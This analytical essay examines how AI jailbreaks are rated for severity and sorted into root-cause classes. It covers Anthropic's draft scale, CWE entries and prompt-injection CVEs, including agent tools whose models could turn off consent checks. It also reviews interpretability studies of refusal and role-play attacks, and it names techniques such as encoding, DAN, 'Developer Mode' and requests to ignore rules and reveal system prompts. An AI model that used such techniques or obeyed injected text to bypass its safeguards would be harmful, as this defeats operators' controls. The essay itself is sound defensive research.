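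The initial level is a floor. Reviewers can raise it if they think the scores understate the real risk, but they can't lower it. This limits how far a developer that rates its own model can use its discretion to play down a finding, although it can still choose low scores on the axes. Anthropic gives three examples of grounds for raising a level:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
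- There is no near-term fix, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings to create a much greater risk.

### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used Java logging library Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers.

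Suppose they do so in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is then large, because the attacker learns of a way into a huge number of systems that they could not have learned elsewhere. If the technique works only on this one flaw, it scores zero for breadth, and the total may understate the danger. But reviewers could raise the level on the first ground above, since Log4Shell was a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

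Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model with the same result. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the level differs because other tools can now do it too.

Anthropic applied the same reasoning to Amazon's report. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, the capability gain was close to zero, and the finding would rate at or near the bottom of the scale. CNAS had proposed treating "already-available capabilities" as low severity four days before Anthropic outlined its own criteria, and comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm it can do. Both points weaken the suspicion that Anthropic designed the scale to produce this answer, though the suspicion is fair because Anthropic published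 the scale just after the dispute.

The existing tools used for comparison include other companies' models, so if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models get lower severity ratings. Each rating could be accurate about the harm that one jailbreak adds, even as the total harm from all the models keeps growing.

### Other severity scales

CNAS's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and unlocks closely resemble Anthropic's breadth and capability gain, and diffusion combines how easily people can obtain a jailbreak with how easily they can reproduce it. The main difference is depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, over a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. CNAS also counts a jailbreak as more universal if it works across several domains, such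 as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity.

An older score, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives more weight to how many products are affected. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores tactics from 0 to 10, with 40% based on how many vendors and models a tactic affects, 30% on how flexibly it works across subjects and 30% on how dangerous the outputs are. A tactic that worked on every model and subject but produced nothing dangerous could score 7 out of 10, whereas Anthropic's draft would rate it CJS-0. Anthropic's rating is more useful for deciding whether there is an emergency, though 0DIN's helps more with finding flaws that vendors share.

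The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a system similar to CVSS that grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Anthropic had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI, as partners in writing that draft, so the Forum's proposal brings in another leading developer.

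OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers AI flaws in general, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that an independent body of this kind should also maintain the jailbreak scale, because developers would otherwise rate flaws in their own products. Its author helped found the OWASP project and so isn't neutral, but Gleave's experience with developers supports the concern.

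### What happened to CVSS

CVSS has given software security a common severity scale for nearly two decades, and Anthropic cites it as a precedent. But Resilient Cyber cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, which found that using CVSS severity alone to choose which vulnerabilities to fix was no better than choosing at random.

Attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities, and a high CVSS score doesn't mean that a flaw is in that share. The usual CVSS score measures how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it. It leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, and how much the owner depends on that machine.

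Two newer systems fill some of these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy requires. However, EPSS doesn't account for how important a system is to its owner.

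The other is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree. Its users answer questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers are already exploiting it and whether they could automate the attack, and the answers determine how urgently to act. US federal policy now favours this approach. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 replaced repair requirements based on CVSS scores with SSVC.

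This shows only that a severity score is a poor guide to urgency unless people combine it with evidence about real attacks and the systems at risk. It doesn't show that weakness classes should come first, because CISA replaced one way of setting priorities with another, SSVC, and neither takes into account what kind of mistake caused a flaw.

Anthropic's draft avoids part of this problem because it compares a jailbreak with existing tools and accounts for how easily attackers can obtain it. But it has no axis for whether anyone is using the jailbreak to cause harm, though Anthropic gives active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class. Anthropic promises to begin deploying mitigations for that class as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft also has no axis for what a particular copy of the model can do. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique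 poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent with access to a company's production systems. CNAS's depth axis covers some of this difference, but the company running the agent would have to assess the rest.

Evidence about real attacks will also be harder to collect for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Security companies can often see in network traffic when someone tries to exploit a software flaw, but a jailbreak usually looks like any other chatbot conversation, and only the company running the model can read it. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, probably nobody else will see the jailbreak.

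Researchers could eventually check whether high CJS levels predict real misuse, as they did for CVSS. This would require matching each rating to later attacks, which means recognising the same jailbreak when it turns up again.

### Why a level cannot identify a jailbreak

A severity level doesn't help with that matching, because it can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Suppose a researcher spends months developing a jailbreak and reports it privately, so it scores zero for discoverability. Then someone posts the prompt online, and it gets the full discoverability score, which may raise its level. A year later, ordinary tools can do everything the jailbreak made possible, and the level falls to CJS-0.

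Different jailbreaks will also share a severity level. Iyer and colleagues counted 2,521 attacks. If reviewers divided these evenly among five levels, each level would contain about 500, and an attack's level would not indicate whether a fix for it would affect the others. Software security avoids this confusion because a vulnerability's CVE identifier stays the same even if its severity score or CWE label changes.

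Some parts of the CJS rating depend on a classification. To score breadth, a reviewer has to decide what counts as the same technique. If an attacker replaces Base64 with another encoding for each new task, the reviewer could count this as one broad technique or several narrow ones, and the level may depend on the choice. A reviewer can also raise the level because a jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings, but must first be able to find the relevant ones.

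The lack of a near-term fix depends most directly on the underlying weakness. If Moussouris is right that removing the ability behind the Amazon finding would make Fable 5 worse at fixing bugs, the finding exploited a fundamental capability, and reviewers would have grounds to raise its severity level. But Anthropic had trained a classifier against the reported technique by the time the model returned. Whether a near-term fix existed therefore depends on whether it had to address only that technique or the model's general ability to find flaws while repairing code.

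The same problem would arise for two jailbreaks with identical scores on all four axes. Extra training might fairly soon weaken one caused by shallow safety training, while one caused by competing objectives might have no near-term fix. Under Anthropic's rules, the second could deserve a higher final level, but a reviewer would have to know its cause to assign that level.

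## The case that jailbreaks cannot be divided into weaknesses

Looking for the cause of a particular jailbreak makes sense only if jailbreaks have different causes. A sceptic could argue that they all have the same cause. Developers use examples to teach a model which requests to refuse, and they train safety classifiers in much the same way. The model learns a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. No set of examples covers every way of wording a request, so the boundary is always wrong somewhere, and a jailbreak is any request that lands on the wrong side of it.

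On this view, a label like "encoding" describes where an attacker found an error in the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers, not a separate mistake by the developer. SQL injection works because a programmer left out a step that belongs at an identifiable place in the code. A developer whose model answers harmful requests in Base64 didn't leave out a step in that sense. They could add Base64 to the training examples, but the next encoding would need examples too. A list of such "weaknesses" would be a list of whatever the training data doesn't cover yet, and it would grow as fast as the list of attacks.

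Attempts to divide mismatched generalisation already run into this problem. But the best evidence for the sceptic is that MITRE still has no entry for jailbreaks, though it has separated attacks from weaknesses for twenty years and has worked on AI entries since at least 2024.

### CWE's entries for AI

As of version 4.20, MITRE lists four weaknesses as specific to AI.

| Entry | The mistake | When a jailbreak would fit |
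|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039, inadequate handling of adversarial input perturbations | A product uses machine learning to recognise things, and an attacker can craft an input that it recognises as the wrong thing | A safety classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one |
| CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output | A product doesn't properly check a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | No check stops the harmful answer |
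| CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | A product builds prompts in a way that stops the model from telling user input from the developer's instructions | The attacker's text passes for the developer's |
| CWE-1434, insecure setting of model inference parameters | A product runs a model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | The settings weaken the model's refusals |

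Nearly any jailbreak of a model with safety classifiers would fit one of the first two entries, so those entries can't separate one kind of jailbreak from another. CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, also describes a missing defence rather than why the model gave the answer. In the usage note for version 4.17, MITRE discourages people from labelling with this entry, partly because MITRE may still change it.

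CWE-1434 is more specific. Qi and colleagues showed that changing the settings that control how a model picks words can be enough to get harmful answers. A product that ran a model with such settings might deserve this label, and the developer could fix it by changing the settings. But this label covers only a small part of the problem.

In CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, MITRE warns labellers that the root cause of a jailbreak may be a different weakness, but it doesn't suggest which one. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), shows that version 5.0 still includes this warning.

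These four entries belong to a view of 17 weaknesses for AI products, which MITRE added in version 4.20 (April 2026). The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in such products, including command injection, cross-site scripting and missing authorisation. In a note on the view, MITRE says that its AI working group has discussed many times how to tell attacks from the weaknesses behind them, that this is still difficult, and that research on weaknesses is at an early stage.

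MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) announces 16 new weaknesses, but MITRE's list of changes shows no additions to the group of AI-specific entries. MITRE changed the description of CWE-1039, the research note on CWE-1426 and the examples in CWE-1427.

This is evidence for the sceptic, but MITRE has offered a less pessimistic explanation. In the 4.17 note on CWE-1426, it says that early research on a new technology typically focuses on attacks, their effects and defences rather than root causes, and that there may be too few detailed real-world cases to reveal patterns. CWE's history fits this explanation. Christey had the same difficulty with ordinary software despite a large collection of real examples, and MITRE has far fewer public records of jailbreaks.

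### What people file under CWE-1427

By mid-November 2026, CIRCL had counted 29 CVE records labeled CWE-1427. Among 19 of them, including the ten newest, 16 concern coding tools, agents and similar products that an attacker could turn against their users, and only one clearly concerns what a model refuses to do.

Three of the 16 come from GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists the earliest as published in February 2025. It allowed an attacker to use prompt injection to steal the contents of another user's private issue. In the second, from July 2026, GitLab's AI code review could reveal information from projects the user had no right to see. In the third, from October, a user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and make it run commands in other people's names. None of these attacks needs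 the model to produce anything a safety classifier would block.

Another three come from Strands Agents Tools, an Amazon package that lets AI agents do things like run commands. GCVE describes the first, from early August 2026. The package's shell tool asks a person for consent before running a command, but the model could turn on a setting that skips this step. An attacker who could get a prompt to the model could therefore run any command on the machine. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.0.

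Three weeks later, Amazon published a record for the same problem in the tool that runs Python code. The model could pass the setting through a second tool, and this again skipped the request for consent. In October, Amazon published another record for a tool that hides passwords and keys, because a prompt could turn the hiding off.

In all three cases, the programmers let the model control a check that was supposed to limit it. They could fix this even if the model kept obeying every attacker. CWE-15, external control of a system or configuration setting, may describe the mistake better than CWE-1427, which describes how the attacker gets in. A label can therefore easily miss a useful class. After the first report, someone looking for other checks that the model could switch off might have found the next two flaws.

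Other records describe ordinary mistakes. In two AI trading and finance agents, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, an attacker could make the agent run commands by planting instructions in a web page, because neither product restricted the commands or asked for approval. Another record, in which Johnson Controls used the label for an installer that could load an attacker's file from the wrong folder, doesn't seem to concern AI. The company probably meant CWE-427, uncontrolled search path element, and typed an extra digit.

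In another record, for the monitoring product OpsTree REMS, a user could tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt. This resembles a jailbreak, but it counts as one only if the developer meant to keep the prompt secret.

CVE-2026-4399, which concerns a chatbot called Millie, is the closest to an ordinary jailbreak. A user could get the chatbot to give prohibited information or do unrelated tasks by phrasing the request as a true-or-false question. INCIBE, which filed the record, writes that this evades restrictions from the model's training. But the record lists the chatbot, not the model behind it, as the faulty product. It also lists version 3.6.0 as both affected and fixed, so a customer can't tell whether their copy is safe.

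CVE records can't support a sceptic's conclusion that classes work for the code around a model but not for the model's refusals. Software vendors routinely file these records for their products, whereas model developers mostly receive jailbreak reports through private programmes. Public records of jailbreaks would therefore be scarce even if jailbreaks fell into very clear classes.

### Vassilev's impossibility argument

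Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has tried to prove mathematically that guardrails, his word for all safeguards, can never be complete. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Resilient Cyber, which reports that the journal *IEEE Security and Privacy* published the proof in June 2026, takes it to show that nobody will ever fully eliminate jailbreaks.

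Vassilev represents guardrails as a "checker". This is a program that receives a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. His first theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. The proof has four steps:

1. A policy bars infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest barred prompt, someone could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer one.
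2. Pick a number *n*, and for each barred prompt consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many barred prompts.
3. Suppose the checker can verify the statement for at least one prompt. Someone could then write a program that tries every barred prompt with every possible proof, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts.
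4. This search program is short, because *n* appears in it only once and takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. If *n* is 1,000,000 and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits. But the program outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any of these statements once *n* is large enough, although infinitely many are true.

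Vassilev's proof doesn't support his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The statements that the checker can't verify are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without this information. The theorem holds even for a filter that blocks everything, which lets no harmful prompt through. Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a statement that a checker might have to verify, but he doesn't show that any true statement of this kind is unprovable. The search in step 3 even assumes that a program can go through the barred prompts one by one.

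A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large to test. The proof uses the same search, so it has the same gap. It must also cover the case where short programs can output all the barred prompts. In that case the statement in step 2 is false for every prompt, and the checker is right not to accept it.

The filter that blocks everything is useless, which suggests that a better theorem should account for wrongly blocked requests. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) does this for guardrails that control which programs an AI agent may run. It calls a guardrail "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. If the dangerous programs are those that behave in a certain way, no guardrail can be both. No finite blacklist can be sound, because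 infinitely many programs behave that way.

A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones. Anthropic accepts a similar tradeoff when it blocks requests as a safety margin, though this does not guarantee that it will stop everything dangerous.

Vassilev's conclusion may well be true even though his proof doesn't establish it. Anthropic also thinks full robustness is probably impossible. But even if Vassilev's conclusion is true, it is limited. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sorted impossibility theorems by the kind of argument they use. They found that theorems based on logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, and that implicit assumptions limit where some theorems apply.

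Vassilev still recommends that defenders search for new adversarial prompts and update their guardrails to cover them, and he points out that his proofs don't tell attackers how to construct such prompts. Neither theorem is about how many causes jailbreaks have. His informal discussion is more favourable to the sceptic, because it traces many attacks to one property, the ambiguity of language. He describes four techniques for exploiting that ambiguity, such as changing the tone of a request or the structure of a sentence.

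### Many attacks, few causes

Attacks can be endless and still fall into classes, as SQL injection shows. People can write infinitely many malicious usernames, but parameterised queries stop them all without anyone listing them. Similarly, a proof that another jailbreak always exists would not settle whether a few causes explain most of the known ones.

Jailbreaks could also share one general cause and still have more specific causes worth naming. SQL injection and cross-site scripting both happen when a program fails to keep data separate from instructions, and CWE groups them under the pillar "improper neutralisation". Their separate entries are still useful because developers fix SQL injection with parameterised queries and cross-site scripting by encoding special characters in web pages. "An incomplete learned boundary" could be the general entry for jailbreaks, with narrower ones beneath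 it.

The sceptic can reasonably reply that a database and a browser need separate repairs because they are separate programs, whereas a jailbreak exploits a single model, with a single set of learned numbers and no obvious place to divide it. Cisco makes the related argument in a blog post that AI systems generally don't keep control and data apart as traditional software does, which makes their weaknesses harder to find and manage.

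MITRE thinks this difference matters less than many AI researchers suppose. CWE mostly describes weaknesses as potentially insecure "behavior", which can come from code, design, configuration or data. An entry for a jailbreak weakness therefore wouldn't have to identify a faulty line of code or a particular part of the model. MITRE already applies this idea in CWE-1427, which lists training that doesn't account for malicious inputs as a possible source of the weakness.

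Defining a weakness as an insecure behaviour answers the objection that a model has no parts to blame, but this definition is too broad. "Answers harmful requests in Base64" would qualify, although it only restates the name of an attack. To do more than rename an attack, an entry would have to describe a behaviour that several dissimilar attacks exploit and that a developer can change.

Shallow safety training comes closest to meeting this standard. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, and two attacks that don't resemble harmful openings also became less effective. That should not have happened if every jailbreak were an unrelated hole in the boundary. But one of the two attacks kept half its success rate, so even this cause leaves a lot unexplained. Role confusion is another candidate, but it covers only the jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted speaker.

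So far, a list of jailbreak weaknesses would have a few specific entries and one general entry for everything else, but it could still be useful. CWE is incomplete after twenty years, as the 16 additions in version 5.0 show, yet developers have repaired flaws it does describe. Resilient Cyber draws the same comparison, noting that the security industry never fully eliminated SQL injection or cross-site scripting but learned to manage them.

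The danger is that labellers would put nearly everything under the general entry, as they do with CWE's broad entry for improper input validation. But if researchers kept testing possible causes and most jailbreaks still fitted only the general entry, the sceptic would have a much stronger case than anyone can make now.

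## Can the cause of a jailbreak be established?

The four approaches disagree first about whether anyone can establish the cause of a jailbreak. To test a suspected root cause, researchers change one property of the system, keep everything else the same, and rerun the jailbreak along with others thought to share that cause. If they all stop working while unrelated jailbreaks still work, the property is probably the root cause.

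A label chosen by reading the prompt is only a guess about the outcome of this test. For example, existing taxonomies give different causes for role-play attacks, and rereading the prompt can't show which is right. The related jailbreaks matter too, because changes that stop the same attack can differ in which others they stop, as in the integer-overflow chain.

A change can also stop a jailbreak by making the model useless. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RepBend, an existing defence, which cut the average success rate of four attacks on the open model Qwen2.5-7B from 63.2% to 1.9%. But the model then refused every prompt in two tests of excessive refusal. A fair test therefore includes harmless requests and, ideally, a comparison with a change of similar size that shouldn't affect the jailbreak.

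Qi and colleagues ran a test of this kind by retraining a model to refuse later in its answers. Retraining is slow and can alter many things at once, so most later experiments instead edit a model's internal state while it runs.

### How researchers edit a model's internal state

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Researchers record the activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

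*direction* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs. Adding this direction to the activations of a harmless request makes the request resemble a harmful one in later layers. Chua and colleagues write that in 2024 a team led by Andy Arditi found a "refusal direction". Models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed it, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

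### Two results from 2024 that seem to disagree

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a correction that would carry over from one kind of jailbreak to another. They used 25 kinds of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind that worked well, they averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this average from the model's activations while it answered prompts that had previously jailbroken it.

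Subtracting a random list of numbers of the same size left between 57% and 71% of the jailbreaks working. The corrections derived from jailbreaks left at most 14% working, and most left under 5%. The correction from optimised suffixes stopped every tested jailbreak on three of the models. Corrections derived from one category of jailbreak, competing objectives or mismatched generalisation, also worked on jailbreaks from the other.

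If one correction stops many kinds of jailbreak, those kinds share some internal effect, and a list might need only a few classes. But Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and a letter-substitution cipher. These attacks are the most likely to need their own class, because encoding is the technique that people most consistently attribute to mismatched generalisation.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and tested five open models on it. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On attack types in their training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for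 guessing.

The researchers next took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine of them and tested the probes on the tenth. Average accuracy was now typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model that, according to Kirch and colleagues, had no safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different attacks exploit different internal features, which would support dividing jailbreaks into many classes.

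Both results can be right. Suppose role-play and a rare language disturb a model's early processing in different ways, but both weaken the step that starts a refusal. A correction at that step would stop both attacks, while a probe trained to detect role-play would miss the rare-language attack. Jailbreaks would then have many causes and one shared effect, and whether they form one class or several would depend on where a developer intends to intervene.

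A probe's failure to predict is also weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because the probe may have learned accidental features of its training prompts. Kirch and colleagues did use their probes to edit activations, which raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers, so the probes had learned something that affects the model's behavior. But they ran this test on plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show that different attacks have different causes.

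### Later evidence for shared effects

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) proposed that different jailbreaks share one effect, a drop in the model's attention to the harmful request. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They measured attention to the request as the model began its answer, relative to the same request on its own. On Google's Gemma2-9B, the median fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 while an automated search improved a suffix. The suffix stayed 60 tokens long throughout, so the extra text alone can't explain the fall. They found the same pattern with automatically refined prompt templates and with faked examples of compliance, on four models.

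Hu and colleagues then concentrated the model's attention on fewer tokens, and jailbreaks succeeded less often. They suggest two possible explanations. Attention may return to the harmful request, and the model refuses, or it may concentrate on the surrounding text, and the model writes something harmless that doesn't address the request. Only the first would support their account of the cause, so the drop in successful jailbreaks doesn't confirm it.

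*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a shared effect across subjects in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. A correction estimated from one category of harm, such as privacy violations, also worked on four others, with success rates within 1.8 percentage points of those with the general correction. This suggests that a list of weaknesses doesn't need separate entries for each kind of harm, though it provides little evidence about different techniques.

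Probes do sometimes transfer. In *BASIS* (2026), probes on Qwen3-8B trained on one of six kinds of prompt injection worked well on the other five. Transfer may be easier for prompt injections than for jailbreaks, since every prompt injection places instructions where only data belongs.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

The shared effect may have more than one part. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent harmfulness apart from their tendency to refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests clustered together at the end of the request whether or not the model refused them, while at the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused.

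To test this by intervention, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. According to the researchers' conference slides, the two directions in Llama 2 had a similarity of only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

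The second half of the test is less clear than the first, because "No" is both the correct answer about a harmless request and a typical word of refusal. In an online discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that a model answering "No" hasn't declined to answer. The researchers accepted that their refusal direction may produce only words of refusal, which would fit the theory of shallow safety training.

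Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful. This partly overturns a 2024 finding by Ball and colleagues that effective jailbreaks usually made the model represent a request as less harmful.

Chua and colleagues found the same separation in five model families and used it to compare three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, a persona prompt, weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, weakened both. These differences were present before the model began writing. Once it was writing the harmful answer, the harm signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR but only weakly for CodeAttack.

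Jailbreaks can be sorted by what happens in the model rather than by the wording of the prompt. Chua and colleagues tested this approach by training models so that a harm signal would also produce a refusal signal. For comparison, they trained a model on the same examples using ordinary refusal training.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | Ordinary refusal training | Linking harm to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
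| PAIR (rewriting) | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refusals in a test of excessive refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

The result fits the theory, since CodeAttack produces little harm signal for the new link to act on and its success rate fell the least. But ordinary training did about as well against PAIR and PAP, so the fall in their success rates doesn't prove that a missing link was the cause.

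The last row is better evidence, because ordinary training may have worked partly by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, while the new method made it refuse less. But this comparison still doesn't isolate the link, because Chua and colleagues also penalised their model for changing its answers to harmless requests, and that alone might explain the lower refusal rate.

CodeAttack may not be a separate class in larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, the same method cut its success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%.

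### Taking role-play apart

A single technique can also contain several causes. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic.

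The parts depended on each other. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. The persona, which is what people usually mean by role-play, added only 12.4 points to the other two.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how strongly the activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests, with and without role-play. When role-play succeeded, the difference was 75–80% as strong as without role-play at the request itself, but only 9–14% as strong where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, it was 26–30% as strong where the answer begins. This resembles the pattern that Chua and colleagues found for DAN.

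The comparison had a flaw that shows how hard it is to hold everything else fixed. Only the plain requests came with a short system prompt, so the role-play and the system prompt changed together. Gemma doesn't accept system prompts, so only the role-play differed for that model, and its results showed the same pattern.

Chowdhury and colleagues then intervened, choosing their edits on one set of requests and testing them on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) with those from the same prompt without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, and doing the same to random groups of heads had no comparable effect. For the closing instructions, the most influential part they found was in a different layer, and replacing its output cut harmful answers by 33.3 points.

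A label like "role-play" therefore covers at least two influences on the model, which might need different fixes. But the edits were not very selective. When the researchers shifted the activations by the scenario's average effect, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so in Gemma, at least, the edit mostly made the model refuse requests in general.

### Several causes acting together

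The basic test can mislead when a jailbreak has several causes. If either of two causes is enough on its own, the jailbreak still works after one is removed, and a researcher may wrongly rule that cause out. If the jailbreak needs both, removing either one stops it, so each looks like the whole cause. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove the causes separately and together, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with the parts of a prompt.

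Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, may have run into the first case. They tried 30 attack prompts on Llama-2-7B, and four succeeded. For each of these, they switched off the three internal features that seemed to matter most, and the model still didn't refuse. They conclude that jailbreaks work through many distributed pathways. They could also have picked the wrong features, and four successful attacks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

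In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) go further, arguing that researchers should explain each jailbreak separately. Their method starts with a successful jailbreak and a plain version of the same request that the model refuses. It copies small pieces of the plain version's activations into the jailbreak, one at a time, each time choosing the piece that should bring the model's first word closest to the refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, about six pieces on average were enough to make the model refuse, while earlier methods usually failed even with 20.

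They examined one case in detail, a prompt that claimed to put the model in a "Developer Mode". Two edits restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless questions about code. The jailbreak seems to have both hidden the harm and made the request look like ordinary programming. If most jailbreaks had their own mixture of causes, sorting them into classes would be little better than listing them individually.

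The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Kumar and Ahuja found a separate set of edits for each jailbreak, but a single set might have worked for many, as the corrections of Ball and colleagues did. Kumar and Ahuja also mostly judged refusal by the first word of the answer, which is risky if safety training is shallow. When they edited an earlier layer in the same case, the last edit strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and they couldn't explain why.

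### Causes that differ between models and versions

A cause found in one model may not be the cause in another. When the persona and closing instructions were both present, Chowdhury and colleagues cut harmful answers in Gemma by 68.1 points by undoing the scenario's average effect, but the corresponding edit in Qwen3-14B raised them by 0.4 points. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that jailbreaks carry over between models with similar internal representations. If so, a class is more likely to hold across similar models, and researchers could measure that similarity before assuming that it does.

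Identical behaviour can also have different causes. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed the safeguards from two open models using three methods: training them to imitate harmful answers, rewarding them for producing harmful answers, and deleting the refusal direction. These attacks change the model's weights (its learned numbers), so they aren't jailbreaks in the sense used here, but the comparison is still useful. All three methods raised the harmfulness score close to the maximum of 5.

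The reward-trained models still rated harmful requests as policy violations, while the imitation-trained ones largely stopped doing so. Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety before answering. This lowered the harmfulness score of the reward-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 5.0 to 1.0, but that of the imitation-trained version only from 4.8 to 4.1. They describe the imitation-trained models as unresponsive to reflection, but their scores for Llama-3.1-8B don't support this. Reflection lowered the imitation-trained version's score from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the reward-trained version's drop from 5.0 to 2.7.

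Retraining can remove the cause of a jailbreak or shift it to a different place in the model. Chua and colleagues had to recalculate their directions every 200 training steps because the old ones no longer matched the changing model. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo their defence with about 160 harmful examples. A record of a jailbreak's cause therefore needs to state which model version the researchers tested. Some properties may last longer, since Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal survived training meant to make a model accept harmful requests.

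### Closed weights

All of these experiments used open models, most of them with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The companies behind the strongest models keep the weights secret, so outsiders can't read the activations, edit them or retrain the model. For this reason, Chua and colleagues could not test their method on any closed model.

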